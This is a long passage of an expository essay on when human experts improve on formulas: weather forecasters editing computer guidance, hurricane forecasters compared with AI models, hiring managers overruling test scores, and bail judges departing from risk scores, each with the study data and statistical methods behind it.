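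A list of inputs is easy to provide and easier to use than the promotion details that distracted forecasters in the earlier experiments. But it can only help a planner decide whether to change a forecast. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, they were often right to do so but wrong about how far to raise it.

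## Weather forecasters who edit computer guidance

A weather forecast, unlike a sales forecast, can't affect the outcome it predicts, so anyone can check both the computer's version and the forecaster's edited version against what happened. The US National Weather Service has done this since 1966. According to Dallavalle and Dagostaro (2004), in *Objective Interpretation of Numerical Weather Prediction Model Output*, staff at first copied the figures onto punched cards. From October 1983, a program at each local office stored the local forecast, the computer guidance and the observed weather together. These records include everything an override record needs except the forecaster's reason.

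The people doing the scoring sometimes had a stake in the result. When the service's Western Region published Snellman (1977), *Operational Forecasting*, an editorial note said the region was using its comparisons of forecasters with guidance "to promote the importance of the man."

### How guidance becomes a forecast

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture will move between them. The temperature it predicts for a box many miles wide may be a poor prediction for one airport. Since the early 1970s the service has corrected for this with model output statistics, or MOS. Statisticians collect past model runs and the temperatures later measured at the airport, then fit an equation that predicts the measured temperature from the model's output. If the airport has usually been 4°F cooler than the model predicted when the model also predicted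 a sea breeze, the equation will subtract about 4°F the next time the model predicts one.

Forecasters can then change the result. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) describes how this worked in 2012 at the service's national center for rain and medium-range forecasts. For temperatures, a forecaster chose how much weight to give each model, and software averaged them accordingly. The forecaster could then edit the value at any of 448 places, and the software spread those edits to the areas in between. For rain, forecasters drew lines of equal rainfall by hand.

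The usual score for temperature is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the miss. For the chance of rain it is the Brier score. A skill score turns either of these into a percentage improvement on some baseline. If the baseline's error is *B* and the forecast's error is *F*, then

skill = 100 × (*B* − *F*)/*B*.

Suppose that predicting the normal high for the date misses by 8°F on average, the guidance misses by 4°F, and the forecaster's edited version misses by 3.8°F. Measured against the normal high, the guidance has a skill of 50% and the forecaster 52.5%. Measured against the guidance, the forecaster's skill is 100 × (4 − 3.8)/4 = 5%, which is forecast value added as a percentage. Only the second baseline isolates the effect of the overrides, because forecasters who added nothing to the guidance would still have a skill of 50% against the normal high.

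### Thirty-eight years against the official guidance

Dallavalle and Dagostaro compared local forecasts with computer guidance at 80 stations from 1966 to 2004. Forecasters were consistently more accurate than the guidance on maximum temperatures. On minimum temperatures, they were only slightly more accurate in the warm half of the year, and their advantage in the cold half had been shrinking. They were usually somewhat better on the chance of rain, but the guidance was more accurate on the 48-hour forecast in several seasons after 2002.

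Both the forecasters and the computer guidance improved greatly. By 2004, forecasters could predict the next day's maximum temperature as accurately as they had predicted the same day's 20 years earlier. But their scores for rain forecasts closely tracked those of the guidance. Novak and colleagues found the same link in the national center's forecasts of heavy rain, where forecasters' yearly scores had correlations of about 0.9 with those of two American models. Much of the forecasters' improvement came from better models to start from.

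The comparison also made the forecasters look better than they were for some of this time. The service scored them against one "official" version of the guidance, chosen by what its software could collect, not by which version was best, while forecasters could often consult two or more versions. In the summer of 2002 the official guidance switched to the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main American global model. Dallavalle and Dagostaro report that guidance beat the forecasters on rain in the seasons immediately afterwards. That could be a coincidence, but the switch is at least as likely an explanation as a sudden decline in the forecasters' performance.

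### Averaging several models

*Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, by Baars, Mass and Albright, compared official forecasts with a harder benchmark, the average of MOS guidance from four models. The comparison covered 30 cities from July to early November 2003. The table gives average errors in °F.

| Forecast | Forecasters | Best single-model guidance | Average of four |
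|---|---|---|---|
| First maximum | 2.04 | 2.39 | 2.10 |
| First minimum | 2.26 | 2.30 | 2.10 |
| Second maximum | 2.51 | 2.90 | 2.52 |
| Second minimum | 2.60 | 2.58 | 2.43 |

For the first maximum temperature, the forecasters' skill was 15% relative to the best single-model guidance but only 3% relative to the average. For the first minimum, their edited forecasts were less accurate than the average, with a skill of −8%. The average was also more accurate for rain, with a Brier score of 0.090 compared with 0.094 for the forecasters.

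Averaging helps because some of the models' errors cancel. If one model is 3°F too warm and another is 1°F too cool, their errors average 2°F in size, but the average of their forecasts is only 1°F too warm. The error of the averaged forecast is never larger than the models' average error, and it is smaller whenever some models are too warm and others too cool. A forecaster who looks at four models and settles somewhere in the middle is doing roughly the same thing. Part of the human advantage over a single model therefore came from averaging, which a computer could do just as well.

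Baars and colleagues found that forecasters did slightly worse than the average even on days when the temperature had changed by at least 10°F since the day before, missing by 3.64°F compared with 3.48°F. Their data covered only four months, most of them warm. Baars and Mass then studied a full year at 29 locations in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* (2005). The average again equaled or beat forecasters almost everywhere, and an average weighted by past performance did better still. Forecasters did best relative to the guidance on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal for the season. This is compatible with the earlier result for days of large temperature change, since a cold front can change the temperature a lot overnight without making it unusual for the season.

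### Heavy rain and large edits

Forecasts of heavy rain have their own measure, the threat score. For a threshold such as one inch, it is the number of places where forecasters correctly predicted at least an inch, divided by the number of places where they predicted that much or that much fell. The score leaves out the many places where forecasters correctly predicted less than an inch.

In first-day forecasts of an inch of rain, the national center's forecasters scored 20% to 40% higher than two American models over two decades, according to Novak and colleagues. Their lead held up as the models improved. The score of the GFS, an American model, rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, but at its long-term rate of improvement it was about 13 years behind the forecasters. The forecasters' lead over the stronger European model was 5% to 15%, but it nearly doubled in five years, perhaps because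 they were learning when to depart from that model. For three inches of rain, they had a large lead on the first day. By the third day, they had no significant lead over any of their main competitors.

All of these were single models. Novak and colleagues also compared the forecasters with an automatic blend of several models, corrected for its usual errors. The blend did about as well as the forecasters at both one inch and three inches, and it was ready an hour earlier.

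Temperature followed a similar course. The forecasters beat MOS by 4% to 5% on maximum temperatures three to seven days ahead, even when the MOS guidance came out four hours after their own forecast. Their small edits improved on it by about 5%, and edits of 8°F or more by about 15%. (Demand planners' large changes were also their best ones.) But a very simple correction was enough to reverse the result at longer range. It keeps a running estimate of a model's bias at each place,

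new bias = 0.98 × old bias + 0.02 × latest error,

and subtracts the bias from the next forecast. The forecasters were more accurate than the raw average of the European model's many runs. Once that average had this correction, it was significantly more accurate than the forecasters for days five to seven. The forecasters were working from corrected data too, so at those ranges they would have done better to pass the European average along untouched.

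Novak and colleagues point out that such corrections need many past cases, so they work less well for rare weather, such as a killing freeze or a city snowstorm, when mistakes also do the most harm. This is a reasonable argument for leaving forecasters some discretion, and the 15% gain from large edits supports it. But that gain was measured against MOS, not the corrected blend, and Novak and colleagues rightly ask for evidence comparing forecasters with better guidance.

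*Forty Years of NWS Forecasts* (Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth, 2015) compared official forecasts with experimental MOS guidance from the European model at 79 stations between 2012 and 2014. The guidance was nearly as accurate as the official forecasts on maximum temperatures and more accurate on minimum temperatures and rain. The scoring gave the guidance some advantage in mountains, because it took the official forecast from a map square 5 km wide, while MOS predicted conditions at the station itself. The service had also not yet put the European guidance into routine use, so giving it to the forecasters might have improved the official forecasts.

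### A default that forecasters may still change

The service has since built the *National Blend of Models*, which combines and corrects output from American and foreign models to give forecasters a common starting point. In April 2025 the forecasters' union, NWSEO (2025), announced an agreement under which every local office in the contiguous United States starts from the blend for forecasts up to seven days ahead but keeps the right to edit it. The agreement does not direct forecasters to leave routine values alone and concentrate on hazardous weather, but the common starting point makes it easier to do so. Managers at the national center had gone further by 2014, encouraging changes only when a forecaster's confidence was high.

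Editing also takes time. Cliff Mass, who co-wrote the comparisons with averaged guidance, complained on his blog that forecasters spend a great deal of time editing maps, generally without improving the forecast. He would move them to forecasts expressed as probabilities (Mass, 2018). When the union announced the agreement on the blend, it also announced a plan for short-staffed offices. In an office with few people on shift, a forecaster who spends an hour moving tomorrow's high by one degree has less time for tonight's storm.

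The blend has its own errors, which change over time. The service released version 5.0.14 on July 28, 2026, to fix anomalous temperatures, notably along coasts and the shores of the Great Lakes (*Upgrade of the National Blend of Models (NBM) to version 5.0.14*). A forecaster who corrected those temperatures by hand probably improved the forecast before that date, but the same correction might make it worse afterward. Formulas can also get worse. Huntemann and colleagues report that changes to the GFS in 2010 and 2011 damaged the MOS guidance derived from it, which the service did not refresh until January 2015. A measured human advantage applies to one task and one version of the formula, so the service has to measure it again when either changes.

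### Hurricane forecasters and AI models

Hurricane forecasters kept their lead for longer. The *2005 National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Franklin, 2006) found that the center's official track forecasts that season consistently beat the physical models and much of the guidance that averaged them. In 2024, the center's Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time, according to Cangialosi and Martinez (2025). The following summer, the center started using AI models, which learn patterns from past weather instead of solving physical equations.

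Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* that in 2025 Google DeepMind's model was slightly better than the official track forecast in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific it was better from 48 to 120 hours, in a year when the forecasters themselves set accuracy records. Forecasters did better on wind strength in the Atlantic, beating every model at 12 and 96 hours and roughly tying with DeepMind's at other lead times.

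Comparing people with whichever model turned out best involves some hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which one to follow. By 2026 DeepMind's model was the obvious choice, and it again beat the official forecasts. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through September 6 its track errors were up to 30% lower than the official ones at five days, while the two were about level on wind strength. The evidence is still thin, since successive forecasts of one storm tend to share their mistakes, and it comes largely from the Pacific. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* (2026) counts only one Atlantic hurricane all season, in October.

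The official forecast also draws on the model it is compared with. Freedman (2025) reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* that before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in 2025, the DeepMind model made forecasters unusually confident that the storm would strengthen rapidly. These comparisons measure what forecasters add to the guidance they have, but don't measure how either would do without the other.

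Forecasters also keep the forecast track steady, which an error score doesn't measure. The center deliberately gives up a little accuracy to do this, because an evacuation is hard to plan around a track that jumps every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had smaller track errors overall, but its forecasts swung about while the official track moved gradually east. But a computer could also smooth a track by averaging successive runs, so steadiness alone is a weak reason for a person to edit it.

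The best remaining case for the forecasters is rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025 official forecasts caught more of these episodes than the models did in both oceans, and had better threat scores. But most of that period came before DeepMind's model was in use, so the forecasters mainly beat older formulas. According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center added DeepMind's model to some of its averaged guidance in 2026 and is working with Google on a successor, so its forecasters will soon be editing a different formula again.

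## Hiring managers who pass over the test's choice

Unlike weather forecasts, hiring decisions leave some outcomes unknown. If a manager hires someone with a middling test score over someone with a better one, the employer never learns how long the rejected applicant would have stayed. There is usually no record of the manager's reason either, so nobody can tell whether she knew something useful about the person she hired or simply liked him.

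*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) avoided this problem by comparing managers instead of individual decisions. The study tested whether managers who overrule a test more often end up with employees who stay longer or leave sooner.

### The job and the test

The data came from a company that sells an online test to employers. Fifteen of its clients, with 127 locations in total, used the test to hire for the same low-skilled service job. Hoffman and colleagues could not reveal the job, but they compare it to data entry, call-centre work or grading standardised tests. Each employee works alone on essentially one task. The test takes 30 to 60 minutes and covers technical skills, personality, reasoning and how the applicant would handle situations at work. A formula turns the answers into a score of green, yellow or red. In the average group of applicants, 48% were green, 32%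 yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to use the scores but generally let them hire whomever they preferred.

The main outcome is how long each employee stayed. The median stay was only 99 days. Early departures were expensive because every firm paid for training, which lasted from a week or two to a couple of months. Among people hired after testing began who had left by the end of the study, greens stayed 122 days on average, yellows 110 and reds 92.

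Firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, which allowed the researchers to compare places that had it with places that did not have it yet. In the 2015 version of the paper, Hoffman and colleagues found that testing lengthened completed stays by about 15%. The later version also counts people who were still in their jobs when the data ended, and puts the gain at just over 25%. (Without those people, it finds about 14%.)

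Managers could ignore the test throughout, so this gain comes from giving them a formula, not from replacing them with one. No location in the study is known to have hired strictly by the score, so the researchers had to study overrides by comparing managers who made many with managers who made few.

### Counting exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues call an override an exception. A manager makes one by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one goes unhired. They count exceptions within a pool, which is everyone whom one manager is considering for jobs at one location in one month. Applicants stay in the pool for four months unless somebody hires them. The exception rate for a pool is

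[*Y* × *g* + *R* × (*g* + *y*)] / *M*,

where *Y* and *R* are the numbers of yellow and red applicants the manager hires, and *g* and *y* are the numbers of green and yellow applicants she does not. *M* is the largest number of exceptions she could have made with the same applicants and the same number of hires.

Suppose a manager has five green, three yellow and two red applicants, and hires two greens, one yellow and one red. That leaves three greens, two yellows and one red unhired. She passed over three greens to hire the yellow, which counts as three exceptions. She passed over three greens and two yellows to hire the red, which counts as five, for a total of eight. To make as many exceptions as possible, she would have hired both reds and two yellows, leaving five greens and one yellow. She would then have passed over five people for each yellow and six for each red, so *M* is 2 × 5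 + 2 × 6 = 22. Her exception rate is 8/22, or 36%. If she had hired three greens and one red, it would have been 5/22, or 23%, which is close to the average of 22% in the real pools.

Dividing by *M* adjusts for some managers having fewer greens to choose from or more jobs to fill. Hiring more people doesn't by itself raise the rate, since a manager who hires every green before any yellow, and every yellow before any red, scores zero however many people she hires.

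### What frequent overruling should predict

A manager might make many exceptions because she learns a lot from interviews. She might also make them because she prefers people who share her hobbies, or because she has too much faith in her first impressions. Hoffman and colleagues represent both possibilities in a simple model. A manager's satisfaction from hiring applicant *i* is

(1 − *k*)*a*ᵢ + *kb*ᵢ,

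where *a* is the applicant's value to the firm and *b* is anything else that attracts the manager. The weight *k* measures her bias, which in this model includes honest mistakes. She sees *b* directly but has only a rough private impression of *a*, in addition to the test score.

In the model, managers make more exceptions if they have more accurate impressions or more bias. Among unbiased managers, those with more accurate impressions make better hires, while bias always makes hires worse. Suppose Ann makes more exceptions than Bob but her hires turn out worse. If Ann were unbiased, her extra exceptions could only come from more accurate impressions, so her hires should be at least as good as Bob's. Ann must therefore be biased or mistaken.

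The study found Ann's pattern when it compared managers at the same location, using data on 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points), the people she hired stayed about 6% less time. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 11%. Hoffman and colleagues calculate that employees would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions than at one whose managers were all at the 90th.

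That is fairly weak statistical evidence for an effect of this size, and the result depends somewhat on how one counts exceptions. The researchers tried three other ways of calculating the exception rate. With all their controls, two gave estimates of 6% and 7%, but the third gave about 1.5%, which could easily be due to chance.

In a separate comparison of locations, the test helped less where managers made more exceptions. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% at one whose rate was a standard deviation higher. This compares each location with its own past, so places that were always worse to work in don't distort the result. But managers who already knew a lot about applicants would gain less from a test and might also overrule it more, so this result alone doesn't show that exceptions do harm.

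### Other explanations

Some managers may have had worse applicants. A manager whose greens happen to be weak one month is right to hire a yellow, and her hires may still leave early. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who had similar numbers of applicants, similar shares of greens and yellows, and similar hiring rates. They also averaged each manager's exceptions over all her pools, typically about 18, so that one bad month would matter little. Some managers may still have been regularly given weaker applicants than colleagues at the same location. Randomly assigning applicants to managers, as many courts assign bail cases to judges, would have ruled that out.

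Greens and yellows stayed about as long whether the manager who hired them made many exceptions or few. Only the reds seemed to do worse under managers who made many. If the main explanation were that these managers are worse recruiters in general, for example because they describe the job misleadingly, their greens should also have left sooner than other managers' greens.

The most direct check uses applicants whom a manager passed over at first but who were hired in a later month. Their stays partly substitute for the missing outcomes. If managers had good reasons for their exceptions, the people they hired first should have stayed longer. Greens who had to wait stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them from the same pool, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Among applicants passed over for a red, greens stayed about 14% longer than the red and yellows about 12%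 longer, and both differences were statistically significant.

So managers did about as well as the test when they chose a yellow over a green, and clearly worse when they chose a red. The comparison is probably a little unfair to them, because most applicants were never hired, and those who eventually were may have been the best of those passed over. Hoffman and colleagues checked whether applicants who waited longer to be hired stayed in the job for more or less time than others with the same color, and found no clear pattern. That helps to rule out the idea that the late starters were unusual because they had been busy elsewhere, but it doesn't cover the people who were never hired.

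Refused offers are a harder problem because the data show who was hired but not who received an offer. If a green turns down the job and the manager then hires a yellow, the hire counts as an exception even though she didn't choose to make one. Greens with better alternatives may refuse more often in places where people also quit sooner, which would produce the same pattern as bad judgment. The researchers controlled for local unemployment, then repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many greens as jobs, which accounted for 84% of hires. The estimated effect grew from about 6% to about 11%.

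Refusals are unlikely to explain the whole result, but they could explain part of it. In a pool with four jobs and four greens, a single refusal forces an exception. In the average pool, 48% of applicants were green and only 19% were hired, so about six in ten greens would have had to refuse before the manager had to make an exception. A manager who takes three weeks to return calls could still lose many of her greens to other employers, and she would then appear to be overruling the test.

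### What else a manager might want

A manager may knowingly hire someone who will leave early but work fast. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues used output per hour, such as calls handled or tests graded, which was available for about a quarter of employees. These employees averaged 8.4 units per hour. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who produced 0.11 fewer units per hour, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.08. Exceptions therefore didn't lead to meaningfully faster work, at least among employees who stayed long enough to have their output measured.

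Managers had aims that the study did not measure. Someone at the testing company told the researchers that recruiters always have targets for filling jobs, such as 20 new employees by March 1. A recruiter who is two people short in the last week of February has a good reason to hire a red applicant who can start on Monday. If he quits in April, the analysis counts his short stay against her but ignores what the company would have lost by leaving the job empty. The comparison also favored the test, because its makers built it largely to predict how long people would stay.

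How a firm should handle exceptions depends on why recruiters make them. If they overrule the test to meet a deadline, changing their targets may work better than restricting their choices.

### Whether a firm should forbid exceptions

In 2015, Hoffman and colleagues argued that if managers who make more exceptions get worse hires, firms could do better by eliminating discretion. The later version of their paper drops this claim, rightly, because comparing managers doesn't establish it.

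Suppose people hired strictly by the test would stay 110 days on average. Ann's exception rate is 30% and her hires stay 115 days, while Bob's rate is 10% and his hires stay 125 days. As in the study, the manager with more exceptions has the worse results. But forbidding exceptions and hiring greens at random would shorten the stays of both managers' hires, because even Ann, who is biased, knows enough to beat the test.

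A manager who never makes exceptions still decides which greens to hire. The average pool had about five greens for every two jobs, so she has plenty of room to use what she learns in interviews. The 2015 argument nevertheless treated her as equivalent to the test alone. Few of the real managers came close to making no exceptions anyway. To find out how the test would do without managers, a firm would need a trial like the one at the car-parts retailer, which followed its tool in randomly chosen stores.

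The narrower 2018 conclusion is that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and "not only because they have superior private information". Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms consider limiting discretion, particularly for managers who make many exceptions, but warn that this could demoralise managers and would be bad for those who do know something useful. In a later interview, Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, Hoffman adds that the pattern "was not uniform across all managers". A high exception rate is therefore a reason to look at a manager's results, but it doesn't show which exceptions were mistakes, and it would be unfair to treat it as proof that she is a bad judge of applicants.

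There is also little reason to assume the same result for skilled jobs. The managers in this study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes. An engineer who hires someone for her own team sees the consequences every day, and she may be able to judge aspects of the work that a 60-minute questionnaire does not cover. Hoffman and colleagues cite research by Li and Leila Agha on scientific funding, which found that expert reviewers' judgments contained useful information about proposals that CVs and other measurable facts did not.

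More recent studies of hiring tools have measured other things. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an experiment that compared AI interviewers with human ones, but people made the hiring decisions in both groups, so it tested who should conduct the interview. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias, is more relevant to overrides. It follows recruiters at the job site Jobindex through 66,654 searches in which an algorithm recommended candidates and the recruiters could look for others themselves. Its logs record whether the candidates replied, not how they did in the job. If employers added each hire's start and end dates, researchers could compare these recruiters in much the same way.

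## Bail judges who depart from a risk score

Missing outcomes are harder to recover in bail than in hiring, where managers sometimes later hire an applicant they passed over. But economists studying bail have found a good way to estimate them.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides where the defendant will wait for trial. She may release him on a promise to return, add conditions such as drug treatment, set money bail, or detain him outright. A defendant who can't pay money bail stays in jail. The main risks of release are that he will miss a court date or that the police will arrest him for a new crime. Researchers call either one pretrial misconduct.

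A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with those of a machine-learning formula. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses. In simulations, the formula could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Even a formula that only imitated the judges did better than they did, much as Goldberg's formulas had outperformed the psychologists they imitated.

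Kleinberg's study compares unaided judges with a formula, like most of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl counted. His team built the formula to simulate what would have happened if it had made the bail decisions, so the judges weren't overriding it.

### A city with a formula and many overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who saw a formula's recommendation and could reject it. The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city that had used risk scores since the mid-2000s. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020.

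The city's formula adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, earlier arrests and convictions, pending charges, and whether he is on probation or parole. It produces one score for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest, and judges saw both on a scale from 1 to 6. The formula recommended detaining the about 16% of defendants who scored a 6 for new arrests and releasing everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

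Each judge also received a report with private information, including a full description of the charges, the defendant's address, and any warning from a pretrial officer, for example that the defendant might threaten a witness. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which was by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Angelova and colleagues could therefore read most of what the judges knew, which is rarely possible in studies of overrides.

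| Formula's recommendation | Judge released | Judge detained | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 28,208 | 3,784 | 12% |
| Detain | 3,142 | 2,721 | 54% |

Judges overrode the formula in 18% of all cases. Defendants they released against its recommendation committed misconduct 29% of the time, compared with 14% when judge and formula agreed on release. The first group was about twice as risky, though 71% of them stayed out of trouble. Neither figure measures the judges' skill, because a judge who accepts more risk will release riskier people however well she predicts.

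### Comparing judge and formula at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues compare a judge with a formula that releases the same number of defendants, starting with the lowest risk scores. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 845, of whom 135 commit misconduct, a rate of 16%. They calculate what that rate would have been if the formula had chosen the 845. A formula that released only the 700 safest would probably have a lower rate, but mainly because it released fewer risky defendants.

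If the judge releases a share *R* of her defendants, her result is

*M* − *F*(*R*),

where *M* is the misconduct rate among the people she released and *F*(*R*) is the rate among the same share of defendants with the lowest scores. A positive number means that she did worse than the formula.

This comparison removes threshold preference. If a judge wants to be more lenient than the formula's designers but ranks defendants exactly as the formula does, she will release the same 845 people and her result will be zero. She can only do better or worse than the formula by ranking defendants differently. (The comparison doesn't tell us whether 845 was a sensible number to release. A city would have to settle that separately.)

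### Filling in the missing outcomes

*F*(*R*) is hard to work out because nobody knows what the people the judge detained would have done. Suppose she released 745 of the 845 people with the lowest scores, 104 of whom committed misconduct. She detained the other 100 and released 100 people with higher scores instead. The formula's misconduct rate would have been 12.3% (104/845) if the 100 low-scoring people she detained had all behaved well, and 24.1% (204/845) if they had all committed misconduct. The judge's own rate was 16%, so she might be much worse than the formula or much better.

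The real data have the same problem. Without more information, the share of judges who did worse than the formula could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. It is 0% if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct on release, and 98% if all of them would have behaved well.

Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to get that information. The court never closed, and judges took turns covering it, so which judge a defendant faced depended on when the police brought him in. Within similar shifts and periods, strict and lenient judges saw defendants with similar records. If one judge released everyone with a low score, their behavior would therefore show how low-scoring defendants in general behave when released, including those whom other judges detained.

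Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers estimated the misconduct rate such a judge would have had. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants and 12.6% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and has a rate of 13.2%. Both see the same mix of defendants, so releasing another 10% raises the rate by 0.6 points. If the pattern continues, a judge who released all of them would have a rate of 13.8%.

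In the example, 13.8% of 845 is about 117 people. We already know about 104 of them, so about 13 of the 100 people the judge detained would have committed misconduct if released. The formula would have led to 117 cases of misconduct and the judge had 135, so her rate was about 2.2 percentage points higher.

With real data, the researchers fitted a line through the results of all 62 judges and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. They did this for nine cut-off scores and connected the nine estimates. The formula's estimated misconduct rate rises from 11.5% when it releases the safest 69% of defendants to 14.7% when it releases everyone.

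Many earlier methods assume that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would release, plus some others. This implies that all judges are equally good at ranking defendants, so these methods can't be used to study differences in skill. Angelova and colleagues assume only that the average relationship between release rates and misconduct rates reliably predicts the misconduct rate if every defendant were released.

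### How the judges did

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the formula at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the formula and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2025 with the same 90% figure as its central finding.

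The 90% figure includes a statistical correction for luck. In the raw data, only 76% of judges had a worse rate than the formula, but when most judges are somewhat worse than a formula, some will look better by chance. The corrected figure has a standard error of about six points, so the share of judges who really beat the formula could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to 20%.

The comparison with the formula holds up under a rough check that needs no line-fitting. Judges released 88% of the people whom the formula would have released, and about 14% of those committed misconduct. Among everyone the judges released, the rate was 15.9%. The formula's choices would have led to a rate that high only if the 12% whom judges detained were about twice as risky as the 88% they released. Angelova and colleagues ran a stricter version, extending each line only as far as the most lenient judge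 and assuming the worst about everyone whom even that judge detained. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the formula. Across all their checks, this share ranged from 74% to 98%.

The claim that most judges did worse than chance is much less certain. It relies on an estimate that 14.7% of defendants, or 147 in every 1,000, would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Judges released about 830 in every 1,000, and about 132 of those committed misconduct. The estimate therefore implies that only 15 of the 170 they detained would have done so, or about 9%. But the formula had recommended detention for over 40% of those 170, and even the low-risk defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 14%. For the rate among detained defendants to be as low as 9%, judges would have had to select unusually safe people to detain, which random decisions wouldn't do.

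Some of them may have done so, but more likely the 14.7% is a little too low. If the true figure were two standard errors higher, at 16.7%, the people in jail would have had a misconduct rate of about 20%, which is easier to believe. The share of judges who did worse than chance also varies widely between checks, from 14% for defendants facing felony charges to 92% when the researchers fitted a curve instead of a straight line.

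The paper's claim that the city could lower its misconduct rate by releasing everyone also rests on this estimate. The rate is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. It might fall from 15.9% to 14.7%, but the number of defendants committing misconduct would rise from about 132 to 147 in every 1,000.

### Finding the good judges

If one judge in ten can beat the formula, a court would want to know which judges can. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for single judges are "generally too imprecise" to identify them reliably.

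The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 people. If her true misconduct rate is 16%, her observed rate will differ from it by more than three percentage points about one time in 20 by chance alone. Typical differences between judges and the formula are no larger than that. A judge who is really 1.5 points better than the formula would look worse than it nearly one time in five, even if researchers knew the formula's rate exactly. Those 500 outcomes took more than three years to accumulate in a busy court, and few other experts who override formulas have that many.

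Judges do differ in skill, though. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge appeared to be one point worse than the formula in the earlier half, she was on average 0.69 points worse in the later half. But the earlier results explained only 8% of the variation in the later ones, and most of that variation was noise. Records like these can show that skill exists in a group of judges, but they are a poor basis for deciding which individuals may override the formula.

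To study what skilled judges do, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups. They labeled 43 low-skill because each had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the formula, and they labeled the other 19 high-skill. The high-skill label is generous, since it would include a judge with an 85% probability of being worse. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the formula's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. Part of that gap arises because the researchers sorted the judges using the same outcomes.

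The two groups of judges overrode the formula about equally often, whereas hiring managers who made more exceptions tended to get worse results. The judges' groups also didn't differ detectably in experience, sex, race or political party. The only difference in background that stood out was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

### What the better judges did with private information

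Angelova and colleagues next built a formula that predicted each group's decisions from the same facts the city's formula used. Its predictions show how the judges would have done if they had applied their own habits consistently and ignored everything else. The table splits each group's result, in percentage points of misconduct relative to the city's formula, into the parts that came from following those habits and from departing from them.

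| Source of the difference | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Their usual habits | 0.2 worse | 0.7 worse |
| Departures from those habits | 1.7 better | 2.8 worse |
| Total | 1.5 better | 3.5 worse |

The high-skill and low-skill judges weighed the recorded facts in much the same way, and nearly as well as the city's formula did. Their results differed when they relied on something else. When high-skill judges departed from their usual weighing of the facts, misconduct fell, as it should if they were using useful private information. Such departures by low-skill judges made outcomes worse, as they would if they were the kind of noise that Dawes and colleagues describe in expert judgment.

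The reports give some clues about what information the judges were using. Low-skill judges were nine points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address than a similar local defendant, though such an address did not predict much misconduct. High-skill judges were only three points less likely. Low-skill judges were also more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct. But adding all the coded facts from the reports to the predictions accounted for only about 0.2 of the 2.8 points that low-skill judges lost by departing from their habits. The rest came from details the researchers couldn't code, or from inconsistency.

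One source of inconsistency was the case the judge had just heard. Judges sometimes saw a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while on pretrial release. Such a case has almost no bearing on the next defendant, and a different judge had usually granted the earlier release. Yet judges' release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts before returning to normal. The rate fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and hardly moved among high-skill ones. It fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released did not measurably fall, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest drop.

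This reaction is the reverse of a broken-leg case, because the vivid fact that the judge has in mind and the formula lacks is about someone other than the defendant.

High-skill and low-skill judges also attached different conditions to release. Low-skill judges were about 10 points more likely to set money bail, although the report contained nothing about what the defendant could afford. High-skill judges were about 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision. In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, high-skill judges put more weight on a defendant's finances, mental health and drug use when deciding on money bail, and less on race.

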